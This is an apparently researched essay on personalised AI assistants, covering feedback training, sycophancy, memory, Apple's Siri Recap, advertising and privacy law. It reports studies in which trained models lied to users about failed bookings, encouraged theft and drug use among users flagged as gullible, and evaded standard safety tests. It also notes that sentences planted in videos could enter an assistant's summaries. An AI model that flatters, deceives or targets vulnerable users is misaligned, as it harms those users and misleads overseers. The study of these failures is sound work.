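An assistant trained on user feedback could have the same incentive and would have more ways to act on it. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas an assistant can write an argument to suit the moment, answer objections and place the order. It could make Layla easier to satisfy by changing her circumstances as well as her tastes, for example by signing her up for a subscription that determines what she will buy next month.

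Turning off an assistant's personalisation might not undo its influence, just as users who switched off X's algorithm still followed the accounts they had followed while it was on. Layla would still have her subscriptions, and perhaps habits and opinions she formed on the assistant's advice.

The gap between what people do and what they want may be easier to close with an assistant, because users can say what they want in ordinary language. Layla can ask it to help her stop shopping late at night, which is hard to tell a feed. But her record may show that she buys something most nights at eleven, and the company still has to decide whether to reward the assistant for following her request or for making the sale. With access to her bank account and sleep data, the company could at least check whether she was better off afterwards.

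Other findings about feeds apply less well to assistants. One concern about feeds is that writers learn which posts the algorithm promotes and produce more of them, which changes what everyone sees. A private conversation with an assistant involves no such writers, although sellers may learn to write product pages that appeal to assistants. The political effects on X also depended on a supply of activists' posts, and someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday may never come across politics.

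The lack of a shared pool of posts also makes an assistant harder to study. Researchers could compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, or reorder its posts with a browser extension. An assistant has no chronological version to compare with, and the answers it might have given don't exist until someone generates them. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's cooperation because X let users choose between two feeds. If an assistant let users turn off the user model without changing anything else, outside researchers could test the user model's influence in a similar way.

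## Chatbots that learn to please: memory, sycophancy and targeted manipulation

Feeds learn mainly from what people click on, while chatbots can learn from whether people approve of their answers. Developers usually pay annotators to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kind the annotators prefer. Some also use feedback from ordinary users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is free, but users rate an answer by how it seems at the time. If Layla asks whether she was wrong to shout at a relative, she may prefer the answer that takes her side before she can know whether it was good advice.

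Training on such ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. This can happen even when no advertiser or campaigner is trying to influence anyone.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become too flattering, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

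In a second account a few days later, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

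*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because a trial with users had good results. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings and usage, among other things, so they are bad at detecting flattery that people enjoy, which improves the ratings.

According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, OpenAI also thought that memory might make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no definitive evidence. Its planned fixes included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction and adding more personalisation features. Long-term ratings should help if people come to regret following flattering advice. But as with feeds, a system rewarded for later satisfaction may also earn more reward by changing what satisfies its users.

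### Training a model on simulated approval

An experiment the year before had produced much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training, to win the approval of simulated users. It talked to them about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

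Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the software always failed, but users couldn't see this and gave bad ratings when the model told them, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk users out of the trip. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage theft, violence and drug use. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The model praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

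In these first experiments, all users rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mixture of users. Each conversation began with notes, labelled "AI memory", about the user's history and character. Some users' notes suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved of harmful encouragement. The notes described the other users as independent, and they preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else appropriately.

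In another version, half of the users were gullible, and the only clue was that their notes mentioned red things while the other users' notes mentioned blue ones. The model learned to target the gullible users even faster. In a third version, there were no notes and both groups opened with the same messages, so the model could only tell them apart during the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

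### How much a user model adds

An illustrative calculation shows why the model needs to know whom it is talking to. Suppose a manipulative reply earns +1 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and −0.5 from the rest, while an honest reply earns 0 from everyone. If the system manipulates everyone, its average reward is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−0.5) = −0.47

Training would therefore discourage manipulation. But if the system can estimate the probability *p* that a particular user is susceptible, the expected reward from manipulating that user is

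*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 1.5*p* − 0.5

This is positive whenever *p* is above one third. If Layla's record contains a clue that is four times as common among susceptible users as among others, *p* rises from 2% to about 8%, which is still too low. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 25%, and a third to 57%. Three weak clues are then enough to make manipulation worthwhile, and a continuous record could contain hundreds, although many would overlap.

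Even if the system identified every susceptible user perfectly, its average reward would rise by only 0.02. A company that monitors average ratings might never notice the manipulation, although it could be disastrous for the people affected.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

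### Remedies that did not work

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

They then used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and more often talked people out of booking, which was harder for GPT-4o mini to recognise as harmful.

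Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the targeting. When 2% of users were gullible, the model's scores were about the same as before training, probably because the test questions didn't contain the clues that triggered the behaviour. A better test would use realistic user profiles, including those of vulnerable people.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial assistants. The users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad replies. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual questions and computer code.

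### Later evidence on training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that current training on human feedback may reward manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an AI judge found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of a model's replies about public policy when researchers explicitly steered it to use them, and in 8.8% when they did not. A model can therefore use such tactics without explicit instructions, but these results do not show that training on human feedback is the cause.

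In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one in three collections of human ratings. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference for agreement was often clearest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right about a fact. This weakens the theory that people simply teach models to flatter them.

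The results are less reassuring for users' unjustified claims about morals or relationships. The gap for these was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own questions, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values, where annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Layla's question about the quarrel is of this kind, so her own vote may be an especially bad guide to whether the answer was good.

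Models can also become more sycophantic when another AI does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model using criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Copies trained with the emphasising criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference is modest, especially since the researchers chose values likely to cause the problem.

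### What memory does to advice

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested memory with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each question ended with something like "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

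Some answers drew on the full conversations. Others drew on a memory profile, a summary of what the conversations revealed about the student.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
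| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles affected the first three models much more than the conversations they summarised did. This may be because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, rather than because of the knowledge itself. Models that understood a student's personality better were not significantly more sycophantic, and some models became more agreeable even after conversations that contained nothing about the student. GPT-5.1's result suggests that memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable, although the model's baseline of 41% was already high.

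Accurate knowledge of the user did matter when models explained political issues. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini gave explanations closer to a student's own views only if they could infer those views from the conversations.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the content of a user profile makes models more sycophantic or whether having any profile is enough. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users, each designed to tempt the model into agreeing with something it should question. Adding the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while adding someone else's made little difference. All 14 models became more agreeable with the user's own profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

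A long past conversation with an invented user also raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, even if the conversation was a different user's, while a long series of science and coding questions slightly reduced it. The right profile made less difference when a long conversation separated it from the user's message, adding 3.9 points if that conversation was about science and coding and 1.8 points if it was with the same invented user.

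The comparison with someone else's profile is good evidence that the profile's content matters, but the researchers had written each message to fit its user. Unlike an accountant's profile, a keen astrologer's gives a model an obvious reason to humour a claim about astrology. The memories chatbots store in real use are messier and often unrelated to the question, so the average effect in daily use could be smaller.

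*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports more sycophancy when 13 models had access to profiles and retrieved memories. These studies measure what models write, and people may not follow it. In DeepMind's five-day trial, memory did not make people accept more of the assistant's impossible suggestions.

### When a user's claim becomes a note

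Some assistants choose what to save in their memory. Suppose a user who advises clients on tidying their homes insists that people should never throw anything away, and calls this method "Sentimental Archiving". The assistant records the method as a preference. In a later conversation, the user asks for a guide to decluttering without mentioning the method, and the assistant writes one that tells clients to catalogue everything they own.

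This example comes from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on 1,600 such tasks. Each model ran in two open-source assistants, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim in one conversation and asked related questions in another, with only the assistant's notes carried over. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not.

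The assistants chose what to save, so this difference may partly reflect which claims they already found convincing. But it was still 28.4 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task, and 25.3 when they compared runs of the same model in the same assistant.

The assistant also changed what the user had said when it wrote its notes. In 38.8% of runs, it recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference. In 25%, it left out that the claim came from the user. In a later conversation, the assistant may then treat the user's guess as an established fact and present it back to them as independent confirmation.

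Newer models did much better. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But the newest models from four developers still failed more than twice as often when they had saved the claim (40.8% compared with 16.8%).

### Is sycophancy manipulation?

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them, and mentions sycophancy as one way to do it. Agreeing with people can steer them, even if it seems to leave them with the opinion they already had. Someone who asks whether she was wrong probably has some doubt, and if the assistant removes it, she may never apologise.

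On the hidden-influence account, it matters whether Layla can tell what is happening. Obvious flattery isn't hidden, so she can discount it. But if the assistant takes her side because of a profile she has never seen, she may think it has judged the quarrel on the facts. The influence is then hidden, and it exploits her wish to be in the right. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to single out gullible users is an even clearer case.

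Under Noggle's 1996 standard, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer believes. Williams and colleagues had one of their models write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. If this reasoning expresses a sincere belief, the model is a terrible adviser but not a manipulator, except where it also planned to deceive users for their own good. But training had rewarded the harmful advice, and the model may have come up with the justifications to support it. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

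Klenk's test does not depend on sincerity. Training on approval selects replies because people like them, whether or not the replies give them good reasons. Sometimes people like an answer because its reasons are good, so not everything a model learns this way is manipulative. One way to tell the difference is to ask the same question with different user profiles, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. If the assistant's verdict on the quarrel changes to suit the user while the facts stay the same, the verdict was not based on those facts.

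Some adjustment to the user can still be legitimate. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, argues that influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. If an assistant knows from its profile of Layla that she is upset, it could soften its tone without changing its verdict that she owes her relative an apology.

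### Teaching an assistant when to forget

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell when to ignore their notes about a user. In 200 tasks, the notes included irrelevant facts from another part of the user's life, such as their schooldays when the question was about health. In another 200, the notes included beliefs or traits that should not have affected the answer. In the last 100, the model needed its notes to answer well.

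The typical model failed 53% of the first group of tasks and about 98% of the second. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, at 4% and 59%, but failed to make full use of helpful notes in 23% of the last group. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of those tasks but 87.5% of the ones that tested sycophancy. The researchers searched for tasks that made models fail, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They also gave each model three attempts at each task in the first two groups and counted one bad answer as a failure.

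Removing the notes greatly reduced sycophancy, but it also removes the benefits of memory. One alternative was to give models only the notes whose wording was similar enough to the question. The strictest setting cut average failures from 50% to 0% for irrelevant facts and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy, but it raised failures to use helpful notes from 20% to 97%.

A gentler filter, in which another language model chose the notes, reduced failures with irrelevant facts to 31% and raised failures to use helpful notes only from 19% to 27%. It hardly affected sycophancy, probably because a user's opinion about a subject looks relevant to a question about it. Better instructions achieved a more useful balance. The most successful ones told models to judge each note's relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

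More elaborate memory may make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tested four memory systems and found that the more sophisticated ones tended to cause more unwanted personalisation than a simple search of past conversations. The systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the notes helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse.

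Mao and colleagues used the model MiniMax-M3 to test whether users could correct a doubtful claim after an assistant had saved it. When the user made no correction, Hermes-Agent's later answers on the same subject relied on the claim in 36.3% of runs. This fell to 33.6% if the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% if the user asked the assistant to correct or delete the note. Telling the assistant to treat all its notes as unverified reduced the rate to 27.8%, but could also make the assistant doubt things the user wants it to remember.

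A firm instruction not to save such claims worked about as well as asking for corrections later. It cut the share of claims saved from 22.8% to 14.2% and reduced failures to roughly the level of runs where the assistant had saved nothing.

Requests to edit the notes often failed to remove the claim. After two rounds of requests, about three quarters of the saved claims remained, though later answers relied on them less. A user who asks an assistant to forget something would therefore need to check the stored notes to know whether it has.

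## Apple's Siri Recap and the choices its rivals made

People struggle to remove a note once an assistant has saved it, but a company can limit what the assistant saves. Apple built such limits into Siri Recap, which it announced in September 2026. The feature uses an Apple Watch to listen to conversations around the wearer and writes short summaries of them. It works only on the newest models, the Series 12 and Ultra 4. But Apple has shipped more than 280 million watches (Cox, 2026, *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*), so all-day listening could eventually reach far more people than SenseCam did.

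### From microphone to summary

Suppose Layla is wearing the watch when she argues with her relative. A small model on the watch detects speech without transcribing it. The audio then enters a buffer that the watch continuously overwrites. The buffer sits in the Secure Exclave, a part of the chip that the operating system, apps and Apple can't read. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (Fortuna, 2026) describes these steps, based on Apple's privacy paper.

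The watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the matching part of Layla's iPhone, which transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript. Both devices then delete the audio. According to Apple's support page, the condensed text should be less than half as long as the transcript. It leaves out filler, repetition and anything that suggests the tone of the conversation.

The iPhone sends this text, with some added context, to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI tasks. Fortuna says the context can include calendar entries, the music that is playing and a broad place label such as "home", but not exact coordinates. A model on the servers writes the summary and returns it to the phone. Apple says the servers store nothing and that independent experts can check this. Apple does store transcripts of ordinary Siri requests and may review some of them, though it does not link them to the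 user's account, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*.

The summary appears in the Siri app, where Layla can edit or delete it. If she syncs it through iCloud, Apple does not hold the keys to decrypt it. The app can delete summaries after up to seven days unless she saves them. Apple describes this deletion both as automatic and as something users can set, so it is unclear what happens to the summaries of someone who never opens the settings. She can also export a summary to another app, such as Notes, where the seven-day limit presumably does not apply.

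The summaries do not identify speakers, even as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", though they may include names someone says aloud. Apple tries to filter out financial details, passwords and government identity numbers, but warns that some may get through. Like the privacy audit in Stanford's General User Models, this filter has to process sensitive information in order to remove it.

Siri Recap is off until the user turns it on. Layla could then limit it to certain hours or places, such as her workplace, or switch it off from the watch at any time. It pauses when she listens to something through paired headphones. Apple does not offer it to anyone under 18.

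### Fifteen seconds word for word

A companion feature, Live Rewind, gives the wearer an exact transcript of the last 15 seconds of speech, to help them catch a name or detail they missed. The wearer double-presses the watch's crown, and the watch and phone transcribe the speech without sending it to Apple's servers. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

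Apple wanted people nearby to notice Siri Recap, so the watch shows an animation and plays a chime even in silent mode. The chime was quiet in Cox's tests, and people who were talking sometimes didn't hear it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026).

A fifteen-second recording is too short to document someone's life, but it can settle who said what in a quarrel. If Layla saved her relative's worst sentence, she would have the exact words but not what led up to them.

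### Still in beta

Both features first appeared on November 3 in a developer test version of the watch's software (Snell, 2026, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*). Apple issued a release candidate, usually the last test version before a public release, on December 7 (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Releases watchOS 27.3, tvOS 27.3, and visionOS 27.3 Release Candidates*). Apple plans to keep the beta label on both features after the public release.

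No regulator appears to have ruled on either feature. Apple does not offer them in China and will not initially offer them in the European Union. Both features depend on the new version of Siri, which Apple is also withholding from the EU, so the European delay doesn't necessarily reflect a specific objection to the listening.

### What the testers found

Cox, a reporter for 404 Media, wore a Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap listening all day. In a café, it summarised his chat with a barista, who didn't know the watch was listening. Later, while Cox sat in a corner typing, it summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox hadn't consciously heard some of these details.

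At home, the watch captured part of a phone call his partner took in another room, and his partner's therapy session. The summary of the session included specifics, though his partner said it was inaccurate. Apple says Siri Recap prioritises conversations the wearer is taking part in. That wording allows it to summarise other people's conversations when the wearer is silent, which seems to be what happened in the café.

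*I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), a CNN review republished by IT Brief, describes some benefits of the feature. One summary preserved a detail from a chat with a colleague that the reviewer wanted for a story, and another gave a co-worker the gist of a meeting she had missed. But a summary of a private talk with the reviewer's husband got an important health detail wrong. Many others were too vague to use. One about Thanksgiving recorded only a reassurance that there would be enough food.

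Other reviewers were also unimpressed. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks that the privacy safeguards limited the feature's usefulness. AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026) reached a similar view after a day. Victoria Song of The Verge found that the watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of her life. According to Tangermann's *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (2026), Song attributes this to Apple's decision not to train the feature on the wearer's voice, which makes it harder for Siri to tell when the wearer is in a conversation.

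If Song is right, this safeguard makes the watch less private in one respect, as well as less useful. A watch that recognised Layla's voice could discard any conversation in which she never spoke, including the ones in the café and the therapy session. But Apple would have to store a voiceprint, which is sensitive too, and the watch would no longer summarise lectures.

The reviews can't show how much of the disappointment comes from the safeguards. Leaving out names and details makes a summary vaguer, but the description of a karaoke party as music trivia in the CNN reviewer's summary may just be a model error. A better test would summarise the same conversations twice, once from Apple's condensed text and once from a full transcript with speakers labelled, and ask the people involved which summary helped them more.

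### What a summary still reveals

Deleting the audio removes some evidence about a person's state. A system can no longer measure how fast Layla spoke during the quarrel or whether her voice shook. But if she says she has hardly slept, that may survive as one of the topics. A summary that mentions an argument with her family would also be enough for an assistant to ask the next morning how she feels and offer to order her favourite lunch.

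A summary can reveal sensitive information, such as the fact that someone had a therapy session, even if it gives few details or gets them wrong. Researchers have predicted personality traits modestly well from phone logs without message text, and a summary of a conversation usually contains more information than a log entry.

The seven-day limit does more to hide patterns. A weekly therapy session would usually appear only once among the unsaved summaries, so a system reading them couldn't tell that it was weekly. The limit also prevents some of the help people hope for. If Layla sleeps badly after late calls with one client, an assistant would probably need to compare several weeks to notice. It could do this by keeping its own notes on each week, but those notes would need a limit too.

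The lack of speaker labels makes some inferences unreliable. CNN's reviewer heard a friend's story about someone helping to produce a musical, and Siri recorded that the reviewer was producing it. Stanford's system similarly mistook the contents of a phishing email for its user's interests.

Such errors matter less to an advertiser than to the user. Suppose 2% of users are moving house in a given week, and all of them get a summary that mentions it. Another 4% of everyone else get one too, because the watch overheard a stranger or a television programme. The chance that someone with such a summary is really moving is then

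0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04) ≈ 34%

An assistant that congratulated all these people on their new home would be wrong two times out of three. A removal company would still want to reach them, because they are 17 times as likely to be moving as the average user.

Apple's design should prevent that kind of sale, since neither Apple nor an advertiser can read the summaries. It places fewer limits on how an assistant on Layla's own phone might use them. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that the new Siri needs deep access to personal data to carry out tasks across apps. If Siri can also use the summaries, it could combine their account of the quarrel with her messages and calendar.

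An outsider might also be able to influence the record. CNN's reviewer found dialogue from television and video games presented the same way as real conversations. A sentence planted in a video could therefore end up in Layla's summaries, and an assistant that later read them might treat it as something she had discussed.

### What other assistants keep

Amazon's Bee, a wristband that also listens all day, gives its user more information than Siri Recap does. AI Directory, summarising a test by TechCrunch, describes useful meeting summaries but raises the concern that Bee records audio and stores data online. When Amazon bought the company in 2025, Bee said it did not keep the audio after processing it, but it did keep what its AI learned about the user. CNN's reviewer found Siri Recap much less intrusive than Bee, but less informative than devices like it.

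Microsoft's Recall keeps raw screenshots, which stay on the user's computer in encrypted form. The user has to sign in with a face, fingerprint or PIN to see them. Microsoft added much of this protection after researchers showed in 2024 that other software could easily read the original database. It also made Recall optional before releasing it in 2025. Users can keep screenshots for a set period of 30 to 180 days, or until the storage set aside for them is full.

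In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional setting that lets Gemini draw on data Google already holds from a person's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. Google tries to keep Gemini from raising assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks. Google acknowledged that Gemini could still misread people. For example, it might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that someone loves golf, when they were only there because their son plays.

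ChatGPT saves some facts as notes that the user can read, and since 2025 it has also been able to draw on past chats more generally. Deleting a chat does not delete a note that came from it, so someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a subject has to delete both the note and the chat.

The table compares the companies' stated terms. Apple's date from late 2026 and the others from 2025 or early 2026. Companies change such terms often.

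| Product | What it keeps | For how long | Where | Advertising and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri Recap | Short summaries without speaker labels | Up to 7 days, or longer if saved | User's devices and encrypted iCloud | Neither, since Apple cannot read them |
| Bee | Transcripts, summaries and learned facts | Until the user deletes them | Company servers | No training on audio; advertising unclear |
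| Recall | Screenshots and a searchable index | 30 to 180 days, or until space runs out | User's computer | Neither |
| Gemini | Chats, plus access to connected Google data | Chats for 18 months by default; some reviewed by staff for up to 3 years | Google's servers | No adverts in the app; trains on some chats, but not directly on the inbox or photo library |
| ChatGPT | Chats and saved notes | Until deleted, then usually up to 30 more days | OpenAI's servers | Can use both to choose adverts; trains on chats unless the user opts out |

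Apple and Microsoft both avoid having access to the user's data, but they leave the user with very different records. A thief or a controlling partner who could unlock Layla's computer might see months of her activity in Recall, while on her unlocked phone they would see a week of vague summaries. Recall would also be far better at finding the tapas restaurant she read about last week.

Google and OpenAI can do more with a person's history because it is on their own servers. Users therefore have to rely on company policy to prevent other uses of the data, and a company can change its policy without changing the product. In December 2025, a Google executive said that the Gemini app had no ads and that there were no plans to add any, but nothing in Gemini's design would stop Google from adding them later.

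### Advertising in assistants

Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. It announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would treat text and voice exchanges with the assistant as a sign of people's interests, as it already did with their posts and likes. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see advertisements for hiking boots. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

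Meta said it would not use conversations about certain subjects for this purpose, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. But the subject of a conversation is a poor guide to when someone is vulnerable. If Layla chats about boxing gloves at eleven at night, the subject is harmless, but the hour might suggest she is tired.

OpenAI puts ads in ChatGPT but says they don't influence its answers. It set out its rules in January 2026 and began a test the next month with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Labeled ads appear below answers. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see people's conversations and that ads won't appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Advertisers get only overall figures, such as how many people clicked.

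The conversation still determines which advertisement a person sees. If personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats and memory to choose advertisements. Users can turn personalisation off, and more expensive plans have no advertisements.

The separation matters a good deal if OpenAI keeps to it. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot's sales talk had far more effect than showing the sponsored book first. OpenAI's rules forbid the sales talk but allow something like the placement. Under those rules, a well-timed advertisement could still exploit Layla's tiredness, but the assistant could not argue for it.

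Users can't easily tell whether the answers are independent of advertising. If ChatGPT recommends a brand of gloves and an advertisement for the same brand appears below, the advertiser may have influenced the answer, or the software may have matched the advertisement to an independent recommendation. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions to matched accounts with and without advertisements, and counting how often the answers favoured the advertisers. They would also have to look for subtler changes, such as answers that encourage people to keep talking about things to buy.

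### The people nearby

Layla's relative would have no way of knowing that Siri Recap had summarised the quarrel. The watch notifies the wearer when a scheduled session starts but, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, gives other people no signal. To protect bystanders, Apple keeps no audio and does not label speakers, and it advises wearers to be considerate. Fortuna notes that Plaud, which makes a wearable recorder, tells its users to get any consent the law requires.

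American states differ on whether one person or everyone in a conversation must agree to a recording. Apple says the watch only processes sound and does not record it. In *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature* (2026), the privacy campaigner Lauren Weinstein doubts that this settles the matter and calls the feature's legal position problematic in many states.

Informal rules about recording often depend on people seeing a camera. Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) describes a gym whose signs forbid live streaming and ask members to keep others out of their videos. Staff could enforce those rules against someone holding up a phone, but not against someone wearing a watch that looks the same whether or not it is listening.

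Even a considerate wearer may find it hard to ask permission. CNN's reviewer usually asks before using a recorder, but found Siri Recap difficult to explain because it makes no recording. The reviewer also forgot to turn it off, so it summarised private conversations.

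## Laws and rules on retention, inference and influence

Apple set the limits on Siri Recap voluntarily and could loosen them with a software update. Laws also bind companies that would not choose such limits, but most laws restrict only one of the steps between recording someone's life and influencing them.

Suppose Layla lives in the European Union and her assistant can read her messages. For a month she has been writing to friends after midnight, and few have replied. The assistant infers that she is lonely and recommends a €20-a-month club that introduces people to new friends. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on each membership. This case is harder than the late offer of boxing gloves, because the club might help her.

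### How long a company may keep the messages

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows the company to keep data that identifies someone only for as long as that purpose requires, but doesn't set a fixed period.

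If the assistant's purpose is to remind Layla to answer her messages, it needs to keep them for a few days. But if its purpose is to help her find anything she has ever read or written, the company can argue that it needs to keep everything, because nobody knows what she will ask for. The main weakness of both principles is that the company writes the purpose, and the purpose of a total-context assistant is unusually broad.

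In 2024, in a case the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without restricting the data's age or type. The court left it to national courts to decide what period is too long.

A fixed limit would be easier to enforce. *When your AI knows you better than anyone* suggests automatically deleting conversation histories after three months. That would stop an assistant from noticing that Layla feels low every winter, which she might want to know. But it wouldn't prevent the recommendation, which required only a month of messages.

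In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a stricter rule for children in the KIDS Act, which is not yet law. Under the proposal, companion apps and general chatbots could not, by default, reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The Commission argues that lasting memory lets these systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

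Forgetting can also be dangerous, because a chatbot with no memory of a child mentioning suicidal thoughts one evening could miss important context the next day. The proposal therefore allows what the child said to be reused where safety requires it. The rule covers only what the child told the chatbot, so if Layla were 16, an assistant that read her messages to friends straight from her phone might fall outside it.

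### What happens to the inference when she deletes the messages

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example if they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. This right can extend to inferences. In a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, even though they were the examiner's opinions. By the same reasoning, an assistant's note that a user is lonely is the user's personal data.

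However, deleting a message doesn't automatically delete a note based on it. To have the note erased, Layla would have to know it exists, or ask the company to erase everything it holds about her. Privacy International asks whether an assistant forgets a user's data when the user revokes access to it, and wants users to control inferred data as well as data they provided. Deleting a message may also leave copies of it elsewhere. In April 2025, a security researcher found that Microsoft's Recall was still capturing messages that senders had set to disappear.

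California's privacy law counts inferences about a person as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people may ask to see the inferences a company has made about them. But the right to deletion covers information the company collected *from* the person. A Californian might therefore be able to read an assistant's inference that she is lonely without having a clear right to have it deleted.

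Deletion is hardest if the company has trained a model on the messages. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case. American regulators have sometimes gone further, as in 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

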